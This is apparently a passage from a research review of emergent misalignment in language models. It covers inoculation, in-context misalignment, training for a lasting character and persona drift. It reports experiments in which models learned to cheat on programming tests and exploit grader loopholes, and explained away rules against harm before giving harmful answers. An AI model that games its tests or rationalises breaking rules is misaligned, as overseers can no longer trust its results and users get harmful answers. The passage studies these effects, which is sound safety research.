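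The methods developers use in practice may leave less misalignment. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when prompted with the original inoculation instruction if it had trained on another model's answers, but 11.6% if it had trained on its own. For a DeepSeek model, training on written reasoning as well as answers cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on both its own answers and its written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic inoculated models during reinforcement learning and reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using the method to train Claude.

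MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar dependence on context after realistic training. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and became misaligned more generally. After safety training on conversations, the misalignment disappeared in conversational tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted on its own over many steps. A test that resembles the safety training can therefore overstate how much the model has changed.

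### An evil character or a nearby lesson?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the bad behavior a model learns in fine-tuning spreads most to questions that resemble the training data. They reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. To test their explanation, they compared the original model's activations on the training prompts with its activations on 822 other prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and measured how evil its answer to each prompt was.

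The closer a prompt had been to the training data, the more evil the answer became. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. The researchers could therefore estimate before the harmful training which prompts would bring out the worst answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. After training on bad careers advice, the model gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, but also to some questions about its own views.

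Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that were only instructed to be evil. In the instructed models, distance had almost no correlation with evil on average. They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching to an evil character.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. The average for the instructed models was −0.08, but the four models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so some showed strong patterns in opposite directions. And a character need not behave the same way everywhere. A crook might cheat customers more readily than friends, which would also make the worst behaviour cluster around the original lesson.

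Allowing a model a different character for every context makes the character mapping harder to disprove, because almost any pattern of good and bad answers then fits. The distance account makes a definite prediction that can fail, but it doesn't explain why the same insecure code is nearly harmless when a teacher asks for it. The two accounts may work together, with the apparent intention behind the examples affecting how bad the learned behavior is and similarity affecting where it appears.

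### Bad examples in the context

Buckman's evolution mapping predicts that a model's trained character will hold if the bad examples are only in its context. Initial results matched this prediction, as the researchers reported in the 2025 slides that they couldn't reproduce emergent misalignment through in-context learning.

Later work found that it can happen. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Afonin and colleagues with the first such result and examine when it occurs. Liu, Wang and colleagues put eight pieces of risky advice about money or sport in the context of Gemini 3.1 Pro and then asked it unrelated questions. The same advice appeared in one version as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue, and in the other as documents to consult.

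With the documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. With the pattern, the rate was higher by 30 percentage points for money and 32 for sport. The difference remained when the researchers removed every question related to money, danger, medicine or crime. As with inoculation, the same bad text had very different effects depending on what it implied about the model's role.

An explicit request to continue had an even larger effect. When the financial advice appeared as a log of an assistant's past answers, 3.9% of new answers were misaligned. Asking the model to keep the same style and attitude raised this to 52.3%. But a request to continue a harmful attitude is close to a request for harmful answers, so this result is weaker evidence of a change in character than the effect of the pattern alone.

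Several other leading models showed no difference between the two versions, so whether trained character withstands bad examples in the context depends on the model. When it fails, it can fail after eight examples rather than thousands. The effect of those examples ends with the conversation, whereas the insecure-code models were misaligned in every new conversation.

### Training a character that lasts

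In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether good behavior learned in some settings can spread to others, as bad behavior can. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in subjects such as health and law, and rewarded 15 traits, including honesty and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and benefit to users than one given the same amount of ordinary training. When the added conversations were only about health, it still improved on 17 of 19 tests about other things, including cheating at programming.

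When the researchers kept the conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so practice on the same subjects wasn't enough. Similarly, training on insecure code wasn't enough to cause emergent misalignment without a suggestion of bad intent.

They then took one model with this reinforcement learning and one without any, and fine-tuned both on bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell.

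| Test | Without reinforcement learning | With rewards for good traits |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of health answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give bad medical advice, but the second kept much more of its good behaviour elsewhere. This is close to what the upbringing mapping predicts for the dealer's model. However, the first model had no reinforcement learning, which seriously limits the comparison. A large amount of any reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge.

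The trained traits also held up better against instructions that opposed them. When the researchers told the model to behave like a bad medical adviser, its average score on health tests fell by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning. An instruction to be a careful adviser helped both models equally, so the training hadn't made the model ignore instructions in general.

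### Rewards for breaking the rules

Jagadeesh and colleagues used demonstrations for their harmful fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for acting against its character, sometimes by accident, as when a programming task gives full marks to a program that cheats on its tests. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They first trained copies of it to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never cheat on an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model had neither of the last two preferences, so the researchers could be sure that these came from their training.

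They then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. On new tasks that could only be passed by cheating, the original model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. The copies with the trained character also learned to cheat. Mixing in questions that rewarded following the rules, including the rule against cheating, didn't reduce the cheating.

Outside programming, part of the character survived. One test used written tasks with an obvious loophole, such as a thank-you note that a grader scores by counting words like "grateful". After both had the same new training, the character-trained copies exploited these loopholes about half as often as the original model. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived too, but the preference for America, which came from the same earlier training, often faded, even when the new training didn't oppose it. The reasons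 a model had learned for its rules made little difference.

In a separate experiment, the rewards favoured answers that broke the rule against harm. The copies learned this more slowly than the original model but ended up breaking the rule about as often. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers.

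This looks like the gradual distortion that one commenter on the persona selection model predicted. People under pressure sometimes explain away their rules in a similar way. A model may therefore still express its trained character when it writes about its rules, even if that character doesn't control its actions.

The model had 20 billion weights, and the researchers trained each version of the character only once, so larger models may behave differently. Other results are mixed. Khursheed and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), as evidence that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles can persist through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. They also cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly during further training in other abilities. But Korbak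 and colleagues found that some effects of training on documents about good AI behaviour disappeared during later training, and Baines and colleagues found that a small share of conflicting data could erase them.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that a model's character lasts better when later training doesn't reward opposing traits. Similarly, ordinary life events change people less than therapy that targets a trait. But a developer may not know which traits a reward opposes until the model has found a way to cheat.

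### Long conversations

A model's character can shift during a long conversation even if its weights don't change. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), in which Lu and colleagues identified a direction separating the Assistant from other characters, measured this shift over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. In conversations about coding and writing, the activations stayed close to the Assistant end of that direction. They moved well away from it when the user discussed emotional problems, as in therapy, or asked philosophical questions about the model's self-awareness, even though nobody was trying to make the model misbehave.

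A character that comes only from a prompt can also fade. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which a Llama 2 model drifted significantly within eight rounds of conversation with itself. One possible cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the original instruction gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. If an attention head weighted every token equally, a 200-token instruction would get 20% of its attention in a 1,000-token conversation and 1% in a 20,000-token one. Real heads weight tokens unequally, so this example shows only the direction of the effect.

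Character in the weights doesn't get diluted in this way, because the network uses the same weights for every token. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* reports that when a prompted character fades, models eventually return to their default patterns of response. For an assistant, those defaults come largely from post-training, so in this respect the trained character outlasts the prompted one. The therapy conversations show that the default can also shift, but it returns when a new conversation begins, whereas the effects of months in bad company stay with a person from one day to the next.
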